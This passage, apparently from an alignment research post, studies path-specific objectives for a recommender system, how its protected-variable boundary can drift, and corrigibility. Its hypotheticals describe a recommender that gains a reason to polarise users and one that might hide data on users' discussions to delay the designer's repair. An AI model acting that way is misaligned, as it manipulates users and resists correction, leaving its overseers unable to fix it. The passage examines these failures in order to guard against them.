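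A boundary could move in the same way. Suppose the recommender holds a user's opinion fixed, then learns about her answers to the platform's opinion survey, which match her opinion in all its data. If the boundary moves from her opinion to her answers, the recommender ignores its effect on her answers and counts its effect on her opinion. It protects as many variables as before and forecasts just as well, but it now has a reason to polarise people. A designer who checks the survey variable will find that the recommender ignores its effect on that variable, as instructed.

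The natural latents theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns information. Two variables that always agree carry the same information, so a translation can't be right about one and wrong about the other. But an intervention can change one without changing the other. Bribing users to give moderate answers changes their survey answers, Y, but not their opinions, X. One commenter on the counterexample about the million-bit channel proposed that a measure of the distance between two models should take interventions into account. This seems essential for a boundary. The designer needs cases in which opinions and survey answers differ, and has to create new ones whenever the agent learns about another variable that tracks opinion.

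If those tests show that the boundary has moved, or has started to miss a path, the designer has to redraw it, and the agent has to let her. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a goal *corrigible* if the agent's best actions would be the same even if its goal were guaranteed to survive any update sent through the proper channels. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by blocking an update.

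A path-specific recommender needn't meet this definition. The one that overlooks the path through friends gives political posts a score of 6.3. If the designer repairs the boundary, the repaired version will show apolitical posts, which are worth 4.7 by the current score. If the current recommender plans ahead, it therefore stands to lose 1.6 clicks per hundred posts from the repair, and might hide the data on users' discussions to delay it. Protecting users' opinions doesn't give it any reason to protect the designer's ability to correct the boundary. She would have to build that in separately, before the agent's model changes.
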